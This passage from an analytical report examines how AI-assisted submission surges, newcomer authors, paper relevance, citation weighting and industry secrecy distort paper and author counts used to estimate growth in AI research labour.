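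The 2026 count includes only valid submissions in the required format, while the 60,000 may include others. But if a fifth of the 60,000 were invalid, the growth would still be 90 log points. Resubmission can't explain the jump either. NeurIPS rejected about 23,000 papers in 2026, and even if all of them had gone to ICLR, 37,000 other submissions would remain, almost twice the previous year's total.

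Other records grew more slowly. The table compares the latest year with the one before it or, for NeurIPS, with the average for 2021 to 2025. ITCS and SODA are theoretical computer science conferences.

| Record | Latest comparison | Growth | Log points | Log points a year before that | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR submissions | 2026 to 2027 | 200% | 110 | 51 | STOC |
| ITCS submissions | 2026 to 2027 | 66% | 51 | – | STOC |
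| SODA submissions | 2026 to 2027 | 50% | 41 | – | STOC |
| NeurIPS submissions | 2025 to 2026 | 42% | 35 | 22 | Arbuzov and colleagues |
| arXiv, mathematics outside computer science | January–September, 2025 to 2026 | 44% | 36 | 6 | Contaldi |
| arXiv, artificial intelligence (cs.AI) | same | 43% | 36 | 34 | Contaldi |
| arXiv, machine learning (cs.LG) | same | 25% | 23 | 18 | Contaldi |
| arXiv, language (cs.CL) | same | 19% | 18 | 19 | Contaldi |

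The NeurIPS figures, including the 30,709 submissions in 2026, come from *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026). The journal TMLR used to receive 500 submissions in about 60 days, but has since received that many in 19 days.

Contaldi places a break in arXiv's overall growth between December 2025 and February 2026, just after several companies released models that could work through long tasks on their own. From then until September, submissions outside computer science were 17 per cent above their earlier trend. The increase was largest in mathematics and generally smaller in fields that depend on experiments or observation. In particle physics, growth in theory papers rose from 4.3 to 21.6 per cent a year, while growth in experimental papers fell from 13.8 to 10.6 per cent. Contaldi is the only author of his paper, but an AI model collected the data,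 ran the analysis and wrote the first draft under his direction.

arXiv's artificial intelligence and language categories show no such break, which is odd given that ICLR submissions tripled. The artificial intelligence category was already growing so fast that a further increase might not stand out. arXiv's stricter endorsement rule of January 2026 probably kept out some newcomers who could still submit to a conference, and authors may be sending conferences papers that they don't post publicly. An analyst would estimate growth of 23 log points for 2026 from arXiv's machine learning category and 110 from ICLR's latest year.

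### How much work is behind the new papers

ICLR now requires each submission to include a section on its use of AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) covers 150 randomly drawn submissions to the 2027 conference. In the most extensive use declared among them, an agent planned and ran the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the main text, while the authors reviewed each step.

Some papers had less checking than that. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, lists 20 ICLR submissions that appear unfinished. Most contain results labelled as placeholders or blanks where results should be. He cautions that this does not show whether AI was involved or whether anyone meant to deceive. Twenty papers are a tiny part of 60,000, though he included only cases he had checked by hand.

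Shah is also an editor-in-chief of TMLR, and in August 2026 he invited authors to discuss ten papers that he was about to reject. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that he held meetings about seven of the papers, and that in three of them the authors could not answer basic questions about their own work. The result can't be generalised to all submissions, because he chose only papers facing rejection, but it does show that a name on a paper no longer guarantees that the person did the research.

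In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a single unreleased model, Retraction Watch reported. Computer scientists on arXiv average about half a paper each per year. If labour were measured by counting papers at that rate, the 722 manuscripts would count as a year's work by more than 1,400 people.

AI tools can also add human work to a paper. For the 2027 conference, ICLR (2026) offered each author one free run of a Google system that comments on drafts. When ICML authors used an earlier version, 31 per cent of the respondents with experimental results said its comments had led them to run new experiments. So k may not have risen for every paper, and applying one factor to all the 2026 counts would not correct them.

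### Whether author counts hold up better

Up to 2025, the numbers of machine learning papers and authors grew at almost the same rate. If AI systems only helped the same people write more papers, the number of papers would now grow faster than the number of authors, and the author count would still track labour. But AI systems also help people publish who could not before, and each of them adds one to the author count.

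Mathematics on arXiv shows how large this effect can be. The number of mathematics papers outside computer science rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026, an increase of 73 log points. Contaldi attributes two-thirds of the growth, about 49 log points, to a larger number of distinct authors. The average number of authors per paper fell from 2.33 to 2.09, which accounts for another 11 points, and the remaining 13 or so came from people appearing on more papers. The number of distinct authors therefore rose by 63 per cent, in a field where the number of papers had been growing by about 7 per cent a year. The number of distinct authors in a single month also rises when the same people publish more often, so the yearly number probably grew less. Even so, the mathematical workforce can hardly have grown by anything close to 63 per cent.

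Newcomers matter in machine learning too. *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) reports that ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main language-processing conferences, received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026. Of these, 38 per cent, or roughly 6,500, came from authors with no available publication record. Some of these authors may have published in another field or under a profile that the system could not find. About 20 per cent of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no author who served as a reviewer, and ICLR accepted those it fully reviewed at about half the rate of the others. It expected the share of such submissions to be much higher for 2027.

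A hypothetical conference shows how far off each count could be. In the first year, 62,000 authors submit 20,000 papers, and each author spends 0.2 FTE on them. In the second year, 20 per cent more authors submit 24,000 papers in this way, still spending 0.2 FTE each. Another 54,000 people submit 36,000 papers that AI systems largely produced, and each person spends about a week, or 0.02 FTE.

| Measure | First year | Second year | Growth (log points) |
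|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 20,000 | 60,000 | 110 |
| All authors | 62,000 | 128,400 | 73 |
| Human labour (FTE) | 12,400 | 15,960 | 25 |
| Authors doing research as before | 62,000 | 74,400 | 18 |

The author count is better than the paper count, but it still shows almost three times the true growth in labour. The error comes from the occasional authors, whose share before 2026 changed slowly enough to cause an error of only a few log points a year.

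### New submission rules and later counts

Conferences and arXiv have responded to the increase with limits, most of them new for the 2027 conferences. CVPR had already set its cap in 2026.

| Venue | Most papers per author | Other main rule |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | 20 | At most one paper per author on which nobody is a qualified reviewer |
| CVPR 2027 | 25 | Same as ICLR, with its own list of qualifying publications |
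| ACL Rolling Review, from October 2026 | 20 per round, at most 5 as first author | Each paper must provide a qualified reviewer or enter a lottery for spare capacity |
| STOC 2027 | 5 | Authors are named, submissions are public, and each needs a video in which an author explains it |
| arXiv, from October 2026 | 2 a month per submitter | Endorsement for newcomers |

These limits will not bring the counts back in line with labour. ICLR announced its caps before the deadline and still received 60,000 submissions. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated such rules in a model based on two NeurIPS experiments, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. In their simulation, ICLR's rule on papers without a qualified reviewer blocked 3.6 per cent of papers. A limit of two papers per lead author, much stricter than any conference has adopted, cut submissions by 24 per cent. The model assumes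 that newcomers are as able as everyone else, so it can't show how the rules would affect people who submit AI-written papers in bulk.

In the simulation, people who had entered in the latest year made up 29 per cent of authors but led 76 per cent of the papers that ICLR's rule blocked. A conference's author count could therefore fall more than its paper count when the rule takes effect. ACL Rolling Review gives newcomers less reason to add a qualified reviewer as an author, because a qualified non-author can vouch for the paper and do the reviewing.

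Its cap of five first-author papers can instead raise the number of first authors. A researcher who leads eight projects can give first place on three of them to colleagues, which adds up to three people to the count although nobody's work has changed. arXiv's limit applies to the person who submits a paper, so coauthors can get around it by taking turns. Those who don't may post their papers a month or two late, so monthly counts after September 2026 are not comparable with earlier ones.

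ACL Rolling Review now reviews only as many papers as it has reviewers for. The number of reviewed papers will therefore follow the supply of reviewers, and an analyst would need the number submitted, including papers not selected in the lottery for review. ACL Rolling Review also requires all coauthors to have an ORCID identifier. This makes it much easier to match names to people, but part of any change in the author count after October 2026 will come from better matching.

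### What to do with the years after the break

Ending the series in 2025 is the safest choice for estimating r from past data. The last data would then come from calendar year 2025 on arXiv and from the 2026 conference at ICLR, which had its submission deadline in 2025. ICLR submissions grew by an average of 39.7 log points a year between the 2017 and 2025 conferences. Adding the 2026 conference raises the average to 41, and adding 2027 raises it to 48. If software efficiency grew at the same rate throughout, an r of 1.2 based on the shorter series would fall to 1.16 with one more year and 1.0 with two. A single year of AI-assisted submissions would therefore be enough to move the estimate to the threshold. However, a series that ends in 2025 doesn't cover the period in which AI systems began to do much of the research themselves, and it still includes any submissions added by AI writing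 help after 2022.

An analyst who needs figures for later years can count only established authors, for example people who published in at least two of the previous three years. This should exclude most people who appear once with an AI-written paper, and it counts each researcher once, however many papers a model helps them write. The same rule has to apply to every year. A fixed list of people who had published by 2025 could only shrink, and it would exclude real newcomers, who have supplied most of the growth so far. A rolling rule lets newcomers in after two years, but by then it also lets in anyone who has kept submitting AI-written papers. It therefore delays the problem, and in the meantime it misses real researchers who joined in 2026.

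Neither choice measures the work that AI systems do, although that work belongs in research input, I. The third option is to keep human labour and AI work as separate series, and measure AI work by the computing power that research agents use. Separate series are useful for studying whether AI progress could speed itself up, because they show how much of the growth in input came from AI, while a paper count mixes the two kinds of work.

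Adding the two series requires a rate for converting computing power into human labour. Suppose a field has 10,000 FTE of human labour, which grows by 15 log points in a year, and AI systems do work equivalent to 500 FTE, which triples in the same year. If an hour of AI work can replace an hour of human work, total input grows by 22 log points. If the AI work was equivalent to only 100 FTE at the start and still tripled, total input grows by 17 log points.

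Computing power alone also understates the growth of AI work, since better software does more research on the same hardware. The analyst has to multiply computing power by software efficiency, which is the A in the law of motion, so any error in measuring A affects both input and output. Most figures for computing power are also private. AI-use statements like those at ICLR could help separate the public papers that people wrote themselves from those that agents largely produced. But authors report their own AI use, and some will understate how much a model did.

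## Papers that do not bear on frontier models

Even a count limited to work by people would cover many kinds of research. Much of that research applies existing methods to new problems, such as reading medical scans, and does little to make frontier models cheaper to train. An analyst estimating r for those models has to decide which papers to count as input and how much weight to give each.

### What the counts contain

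Stanford HAI, which puts AI at 40.9 per cent of the computer science publications in OpenAlex, also labels the AI papers by topic. A paper can have several labels, and machine learning makes up 37 per cent of all the labels. Of the 258,000 AI papers from 2024, 76 per cent are labelled machine learning, 46 per cent computer vision, 21 per cent natural language processing and 13 per cent generative AI. The last two topics are the closest to today's frontier models, and at most about a third of the papers have either label.

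A search across all disciplines would add many more applied papers. Stanford HAI found about 80,150 AI-related papers in the natural sciences in Web of Science in 2025, up 26 per cent from 63,547 the year before. They made up 6.8 per cent of natural science papers, up from less than 1 per cent in 2010. On arXiv, Li and colleagues found that the AI categories supplied 70.5 per cent of the growth in computer science, and that machine learning and computer vision alone supplied nearly two-fifths. Those two categories include both new training methods and applications.

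Several studies have measured the share of papers on language models. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, searched for 90 keywords in the titles and abstracts of papers from several conferences and from arXiv's language, machine learning, AI and vision categories. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, used software to extract keywords from 80,814 papers accepted at ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and counted those with the phrase "language model". *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) covers 77 conferences.

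| Record | Earlier share on language models | Later share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, four categories | 11% (2022) | 32% (2024) | Kostikova and colleagues |
| ICLR, accepted papers | 13% (2022) | 30% (2024) | Kostikova and colleagues |
| Five leading conferences | under 4% (2022) | 19% (2025) | Khanbayov and Kurban |
| Machine learning conferences | – | about 20% (2024) | *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* |
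| Language conferences | – | over 60% (2024) | *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* |

The share also varies by arXiv category. By early 2025 it was about 80 per cent in language and 50 to 60 per cent in artificial intelligence, but still below 20 per cent in machine learning and vision.

A paper about language models does not necessarily improve them. By early 2025, about a third of the language-model papers that Kostikova and colleagues identified discussed limitations such as bias or false statements in some depth. That work may guide later improvements, but it seldom makes training more efficient. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) covers more than 100,000 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and reports a shift away from improving model architectures and towards perception, reasoning and interaction.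 The share of relevant papers may therefore have risen if all papers about language models count, but fallen if only those about better architectures do.

### When irrelevant papers distort growth

Growth in the number of papers relevant to frontier models equals growth in all papers plus growth in the relevant share, measured in log points. If that share stays constant, relevant papers grow as fast as the total, even if they are a small fraction of it. The total overstates growth in relevant papers if the share falls and understates it if the share rises.

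In the next table, a field grows from 10,000 papers to 61,900 in ten years, or 18.2 log points a year. Software efficiency grows at the same rate, so the total count gives an r of 1.0.

| Irrelevant share | Relevant papers | Growth (log points a year) | r from relevant papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% throughout | 1,000 to 6,190 | 18.2 | 1.0 |
| Rises from 80% to 90% | 2,000 to 6,190 | 11.3 | 1.6 |
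| Falls from 90% to 80% | 1,000 to 12,380 | 25.2 | 0.72 |

When few papers are relevant, a small change in the irrelevant share causes a large proportional change in the relevant share. A rise in the irrelevant share from 98 to 99 per cent halves the relevant share, as does a rise from 80 to 90 per cent.

The effect can be large, as it is for language models. From 2022 to 2024, all papers in the four arXiv categories grew by 24.3 log points a year, while those that matched a keyword grew by 78.8. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold a year, or 110 log points. If that rate held in both years, the simple ratio r would be 4.5 with all the papers and 1.4 with the matching ones. Two years is too short a period for a serious estimate, and many of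 the matching papers came from people who had moved from other topics. But the difference between the two ratios is much larger than most corrections for team size or split papers would produce.

### Filtering by subject

The most direct remedy is to count only papers on the relevant subject, but keyword filters include some irrelevant papers and miss some relevant ones. Kostikova and colleagues used 90 keywords, including "benchmarking", which also appears in work unrelated to language models. They then used a language model to check the abstracts of the 55,475 matching arXiv papers, and it classified about a fifth as not mentioning language models. Some of those classifications were also wrong. In a test on 445 papers that people had already labelled, the model missed language models in 21 papers that discussed them.

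Filters also miss relevant papers. Barnett catalogued 36 methods used in pre-training (the long first stage of training) for two openly documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Only 10 of the 36 source papers have "language model" or "LLM" in their titles. A search of abstracts would find more, but probably not the oldest, a 2014 study of warp specialisation. DeepSeek-V3 uses this technique to divide work among the threads of a graphics chip.

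A filter tied to one topic can also go out of date. Khanbayov and Kurban found that the number of papers on neural machine translation at ACL, a leading language-processing conference, peaked at 64 in 2019 and has been flat since 2022. Papers with the keyword "large language models" rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. A translation filter would therefore show no recent growth in research while a language-model filter would show rapid growth, even though some of the same people probably wrote both kinds of paper.

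An analyst who reads random samples of papers from both ends of the series to check the field's boundary can also judge whether each paper proposes a method that could make frontier training more efficient. The samples need to be large when relevant papers are rare. If a tenth of the papers are relevant, sampling 100 from each end of a ten-year series gives a standard error of about 4 log points a year for the growth in the share of relevant papers. Sampling 1,000 from each end reduces it to about 1.3.

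A language model could do most of that reading. Kostikova and colleagues had people and models rate, on a six-point scale, how far papers discussed limitations. The best model agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.74 compared with 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Judging whether a method could improve frontier training is probably harder, so the analyst would need to test the model on that question first.

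### Weighting by citations

Citation weights keep every paper but count papers more if other researchers cite them more. The simplest version adds up the citations to each year's papers. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, so *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) counts only those from the publication year and the three years after it. This makes the years comparable, but a series built from data up to 2025 has to end with papers from 2022.

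The weights also favour popular topics and large groups, because a paper has more potential citers when more people work on its subject. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, and those on a popular topic receive 30 citations each while the rest receive 10. If the popular topic grows from 10 to 50 per cent of papers in five years, the weighted total rises from 12,000 to 20,000, or 10.2 log points a year, even though the number of papers stays the same. Dividing each paper's citations by the average for its topic removes this growth. But it also gives an average paper on medical scans the same weight as an average paper on training methods, so the weights no longer help to identify relevant work.

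In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that publishing very many papers in a field entrenches its central works rather than replacing them. New papers are less likely to be read and cited unless they refer to work that is already famous. If machine learning follows this pattern, a useful new paper attracts a smaller share of the field's citations than an equally useful one did when the field was small. Weights based on citation shares would then undervalue recent research.

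Responses to that finding differ on how far it applies. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) calls the explanation plausible. The blog post *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021) agrees but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can check for itself, such as deep learning. That exception is reasonable for a method that improves a small model, but few laboratories can check a method at frontier scale. Chu and Evans say in their supplementary information that they cannot rule out the passage of time as the cause, since a young field may explore many ideas before it settles on a few. The cause matters little for citation weights, because either process would reduce the credit recent papers receive.

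### Counting only the top papers

Prestigious conferences select for quality more than for relevance to frontier models. Accepted papers at the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied rose from 2,445 in 2017 to 19,800 in 2025. This is growth of 26.1 log points a year, almost as fast as that of AI papers on arXiv. Growth ranged from 16 log points a year at CVPR to 37 at ICLR, so the result depends heavily on which conferences the analyst includes. Even in 2025, only about a fifth of the papers had a language-model keyword.

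A more basic problem with counting highly cited papers is that the growth rate depends on how the cutoff is defined. The number of papers in the top 1 per cent always grows as fast as the total, and the number in the top 100 never grows. The number above a fixed threshold, such as 50 citations, can grow simply because researchers cite more papers than they used to.

Highly cited papers also give a misleading picture of who works on frontier models. Stanford HAI found that papers written solely by industry fell from 19 of the 100 most cited in 2022 to 6 in 2024. Yet industry produced more than 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. Companies have become more reluctant to publish, so less of their work can be cited.

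### Tracing methods back from known models

Another approach starts from finished models and works back to the papers behind them. Cottier and colleagues took methods from a survey of language models, found the earliest paper for each, and checked which of the ten largest documented models used the method. Google's methods appeared most often and OpenAI's about a third as often. Barnett applied the same approach to Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and recorded whether each method came from a company or a university.

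The best evidence that a paper is relevant is that developers used its methods. But counting only such papers leaves too few to measure growth. Barnett's catalogue has four methods from 2019, one from 2020 and four from 2021. The count would also miss recent papers whose methods no developer has adopted yet, so the end of the series would be too low.

Tracing also leaves out most of the labour. It misses the time researchers spend on ideas that don't work, and the research of teams whose ideas never reach a model. Barnett notes that the catalogue also omits closed models, methods for later stages of training, and the earlier work that each method builds on. Developers also tend to cite their own colleagues. DeepSeek itself developed 5 of the 17 methods catalogued for DeepSeek-V3.

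A traced list is therefore more useful for testing a filter than for replacing one. An analyst can check how many of the 36 papers a filter finds, and whether it misses a larger share of the older ones, which would exaggerate growth.

### The case for a broad count

Useful ideas often come from outside the field that uses them. Ho and Whitfill give the example of the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output to make networks with many layers easier to train. Researchers developed it for computer vision, but the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, uses it throughout. A count of language papers therefore leaves out the people who invented it. Erdil and colleagues list such spillovers from neighbouring fields among the ways an analyst can choose the wrong input.

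Barnett's catalogue supports this argument. It includes the graphics-chip technique from 2014 and byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into pieces that comes from a paper on machine translation. Barnett also estimates that researchers without a frontier company's resources could have developed about half of the catalogue's methods using only eight H100 chips, a common type of AI processor.

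A method tested only on small models may fail on large ones. If most outside methods do fail, most outside papers contribute little to frontier models, and the narrow count is more accurate. Companies developed 29 of the 36 methods in Barnett's catalogue, although they produced only 11.5 per cent of the 2024 AI publications with known author affiliations. The computation used to develop the catalogued methods grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding methods that needed a negligible amount. Barnett counts only the computation used for experiments in the original paper, and testing a method at full scale often takes much more.

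Universities still contribute methods. They supplied 4 of the 15 from before 2022 and 3 of the 21 since, which is too few to establish a trend. Barnett credits each method only to the paper that introduced it, so the catalogue understates what companies took from earlier academic work. The Transformer counts as an industry method even though it builds on attention, which university researchers introduced for machine translation in 2014.

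Neither extreme is convincing, so an analyst can count outside papers at a discount:

input = relevant papers + w × other papers

Here w is the contribution of an average outside paper relative to an average relevant one. The next table applies this to the arXiv papers from 2022 to 2024. It treats papers that matched a language-model keyword as relevant and assumes that efficiency grew by 110 log points a year.

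| w | Input growth (log points a year) | Simple ratio r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (narrow count) | 78.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 58.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 33.2 | 3.3 |
| 1 (broad count) | 24.3 | 4.5 |

Even a weight of 0.1 raises r by more than a third, because in 2022 there were eight outside papers for every relevant one. All four values also include gains that came from more computing power rather than from researchers.

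Analysts are unlikely to find the right weight by choosing the input series that best explains the history of efficiency. Erdil and colleagues found that often no input series explains that history significantly better than assuming that research effort has no effect at all (λ = 0). Where analysts can't detect any effect of research, they can hardly distinguish a weight of 0.1 from one of 0.5.

The analyst has to choose the weight w by judgement, but can narrow the range by sorting the outside papers. Work on training methods deserves substantial weight whatever data the researchers used, since such work produced residual connections. Papers that only apply a standard model to crops or X-rays can have a weight near zero.

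## Frontier research that is not published

Sorting papers by relevance helps only with published research. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, or 91.6 per cent, and universities on their own produced one. Yet companies wrote only 11.5 per cent of the AI papers of 2024. Training a large model takes money and computing power that universities lack, so this gap isn't proof of secrecy. But the companies with the most capable models have stopped describing how they train them, so the people who develop those methods are increasingly missing from counts of papers and authors.

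The list of models comes from Epoch AI, whose staff choose entries by hand for state-of-the-art results, historical importance or high citation rates. It includes many models that were never at the frontier. OpenAI had 19 entries in 2025, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

### How the laboratories stopped publishing their methods

Companies used to publish their most important results. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, point out that researchers at Google and OpenAI published the Transformer in 2017, the language model BERT in 2018 and GPT-3 in 2020. But in 2023 OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture, training data, computing power and training method from its technical report on the model, citing competition and safety. Two months later, Google's report on PaLM 2 also left out the model's size and details of its architecture.

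Google DeepMind then tightened its rules for papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. The extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." According to Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year and that the rules save researchers from wasting effort on work it won't release. Both accounts can be true, because a company can publish hundreds of papers without describing how it trains its best model.

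Some laboratories publish far more papers than others. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, adjusted for shared authorship. Google, including DeepMind, had 969, Microsoft 369, OpenAI 64 and Anthropic 62. If papers measured size, OpenAI and Anthropic together would be about an eighth the size of Google. The totals cover the whole period, so they don't show when each company began to publish less.

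Two studies of industry as a whole do show a peak followed by a decline. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the share of AI papers with industry funding rose from under 2 per cent in 2015 to over 11 per cent in 2020, and has since fallen by about a seventh. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. They found that the share with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined. They suggest that the papers companies still submit may be essentially academic work by people with academic backgrounds.

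Companies' share of papers could fall without them publishing fewer, since the total grew quickly over the same years. But the number of company researchers probably grew faster than the rest of the field, so their share of papers should have risen.

Measures of disclosure show a similar trend. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as without any. Stanford HAI found that in 2025, 80 of the 95 notable models came without training code and only 4 had open-source code. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their models, gives an average of 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. The 2025 edition added companies and changed some of its criteria, so changes in company behaviour do not account for all of the drop. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in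 the middle.

### What secrecy does to each count

Secrecy lowers s, the share of labour aimed at publication, in the identity P = L × s × k. If a laboratory's share falls from 80 to 20 per cent over five years, its paper count grows 27.7 log points a year more slowly than its labour.

Withholding papers reduces an author count less than a paper count, because a researcher needs only one published paper to be counted. Suppose a laboratory starts releasing only a quarter of its papers, chosen at random. The number of papers falls by 75 per cent, but a researcher who would have been on four papers still has a 68 per cent chance of appearing on at least one. A count of first authors falls further, because most of them lead only one paper a year and so have a 25 per cent chance of remaining in the count. First-author counting therefore misses more of the labour at secretive companies, although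 it avoids the problem of padded author lists.

In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publication records to US Census job records for 42,000 AI researchers. They compared people who left universities for industry between 2004 and 2018 with people of the same age and field who moved between universities. Three years after the move, those in industry wrote 64 per cent fewer papers a year relative to the comparison group. Their chance of publishing anything in a given year was 30 percentage points lower, a fall of about a third. A paper count therefore misses almost two-thirds of these people's contribution, and an author count misses about a third of the people.

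In the same records, industry employed 48 per cent of AI researchers in 2001 and 68 per cent in 2019, but its share of papers rose only from 27 to 32 per cent. The average academic wrote 2.5 times as many papers as the average industry researcher in 2001 and 4.5 times as many in 2019. If academics' output per person stayed constant, papers grew about 2.3 log points a year more slowly than the number of researchers. Adding that difference to the growth in papers would probably overstate the growth in research labour, because Akcigit and colleagues count anyone who has published a paper as a researcher from then on, even if their later jobs involve no research.

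Weighting papers by citations restores some of the credit that industry researchers lose in a simple count. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki et al., 2021) studied 60,701 AI researchers and found that those in industry published the fewest papers a year but received about twice as many citations per paper as academics. The paper suggests that companies write up only the work whose impact justifies the effort. Citation weights still can't credit a method that a company never publishes.

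A delay has a different effect from a ban. Suppose a company introduces a six-month embargo in January. Papers due in the first half of the year come out in the second half, and the rest come out the following year, so the first year's count is about half what it would have been. After that, the count grows at its old rate but from a lower level. If papers grow by 30 log points a year, the count stays 15 log points below where it would have been without the embargo. An analyst whose series ends in the year of the embargo would mistake the drop for a fall in research.

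Some delays are too short to matter for annual counts. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview in 2025 and published a six-page model card, a document about the model and its tests, three weeks later. The card's lack of detail was a greater loss than the delay.

### Staff growth at OpenAI

Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's staff grew by about 85 log points (134 per cent) a year from 2022 to 2025, doubling every ten months. The number of authors in arXiv's AI categories grew by 29.5 log points a year from 2010–2012 to 2023–2025. The number in all of computer science on arXiv grew by 17.1 log points a year between 2021 and 2025.

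Press reports support the staff figure. The Information reported that OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 late that year, while Anthropic grew from 85 to 300. Dear Hueman's *OpenAI Plans to Nearly Double Staff to 8,000* (2026), which relays a Financial Times story, puts OpenAI's staff at about 4,500 in March 2026. OpenAI's staff therefore grew twelvefold in just over three years, or 81 log points a year.

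However, these figures cover the whole company, including sales, customer support and legal staff. Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database of such figures, aims to count full-time permanent staff and excludes part-time data contractors. For Google it counts only the main AI division, so the Google figure leaves out many support staff of the kind included in the OpenAI figure. Companies release the numbers irregularly, and Epoch AI warns that a figure may already be months old when it is published.

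The share of OpenAI's staff who do research has probably fallen as the company has turned into a large business. Epoch AI finds that the growth in job openings at the leading laboratories was concentrated in technical roles that help clients use AI. If OpenAI's research share halved in three years, its research staff still grew by 62 log points a year. The share would have to fall by more than four-fifths, for example from 80 to 15 per cent, to bring that growth down to the 29.5 log points a year of arXiv's AI authors.

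So OpenAI's research staff almost certainly grew faster than the publishing field. But its growth overstates that of frontier research as a whole, since many of its new researchers came from universities or from other companies already doing such work. OpenAI grew partly by taking a larger share of existing labour, as a narrow field does when researchers switch to a new method.

With efficiency growing at 110 log points a year, r is 1.3 if labour grew as fast as OpenAI's staff and 3.7 if it grew as fast as arXiv's AI authors. Both figures leave out the growth of computing power.

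### Partial exceptions

Some companies name far more people in their model reports than they used to. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors in 2020. The GPT-4 report of 2023 named about 280 people, three-quarters as many as OpenAI employed a month earlier. Meta's report on Llama 3 named more than 500, Google's first Gemini report more than 1,300, and its report on Gemini 2.5 more than 3,000.

Such a list is not a staff count, because it covers only one model. It omits people who worked on other projects and can include people from elsewhere in the company who worked on the model for a week or two. It also differs from an ordinary author list, because most of the people on it had no part in writing the text and the order of names often doesn't show who contributed most. Much of the ninefold increase in people listed from GPT-3 to GPT-4 came from crediting a broader range of people rather than from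 ordinary growth in team size.

A model report with three thousand authors makes little difference to a count of the whole field, because they are about 1 per cent of the people who published in computer science on arXiv in 2025. In a yearly count for a single company, they could be the majority, and the company would seem to shrink in any year without a model report. Fractional counting gives each author a three-thousandth of a paper, which makes a huge project look negligible. An analyst who follows individual companies should count these reports separately from ordinary papers.

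Chinese laboratories have been more willing than American ones to describe their training methods. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* credits DeepSeek with three techniques that reduced the cost of its models: a form of attention that needs less memory, improvements to networks that use only some of their parts for each piece of text, and training the model to predict several pieces of text at once. DeepSeek explained all three in its model report, which named about 200 people. However, according to Stanford HAI, companies account for 18 per cent of AI papers in China and about 25 per cent in the United States. If American laboratories keep withholding their methods while Chinese ones publish theirs, a count of papers on training will increasingly measure Chinese labour.

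US laboratories still publish research on safety and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* finds that companies have an outsized influence on research into the safety and reliability of generative AI. These publications keep some of the laboratories' staff in the author count, but not a random sample of them. A company that doubles both its interpretability and pre-training teams might add authors only from the first. Some of this research is also missing from the usual records, because Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability work on its own website and not on arXiv or at conferences.

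### Recovering the missing labour

Patents can identify only a minority of the researchers who stop publishing when they move to industry. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who moved to industry received 530 per cent more patents a year than the comparison group, but from a very low starting point. Their chance of receiving a patent in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points, while their chance of publishing a paper fell by 30 points. Even if every additional patent holder had stopped publishing, patents would identify only one in five of the people who stopped. Industry accounted for 95 per cent of AI patents by 2019, but a company may also prefer to keep a training method secret, since a patent would reveal the method and it would be hard to detect a competitor using it.

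Following former authors to their new employers is more promising. Miserocchi and colleagues began with almost 900,000 names from 89 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2023. They searched for these people on the largest online professional network and found usable education and job histories for about 150,000. They then compared researchers who joined Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta or Microsoft with researchers who took tenure-track university jobs.

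Five years after the move, the researchers at the companies published 57 per cent fewer papers a year relative to the university group. The drop was 46 per cent for AI papers and 65 per cent for the rest of computer science. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that about 1,050 AI papers a year are missing as a result. That is 5 per cent of the roughly 21,400 papers that Chen and colleagues counted at AI conferences in 2024. If the shortfall grew from zero over ten years, it slowed growth in the number of papers by only half a log point a year.

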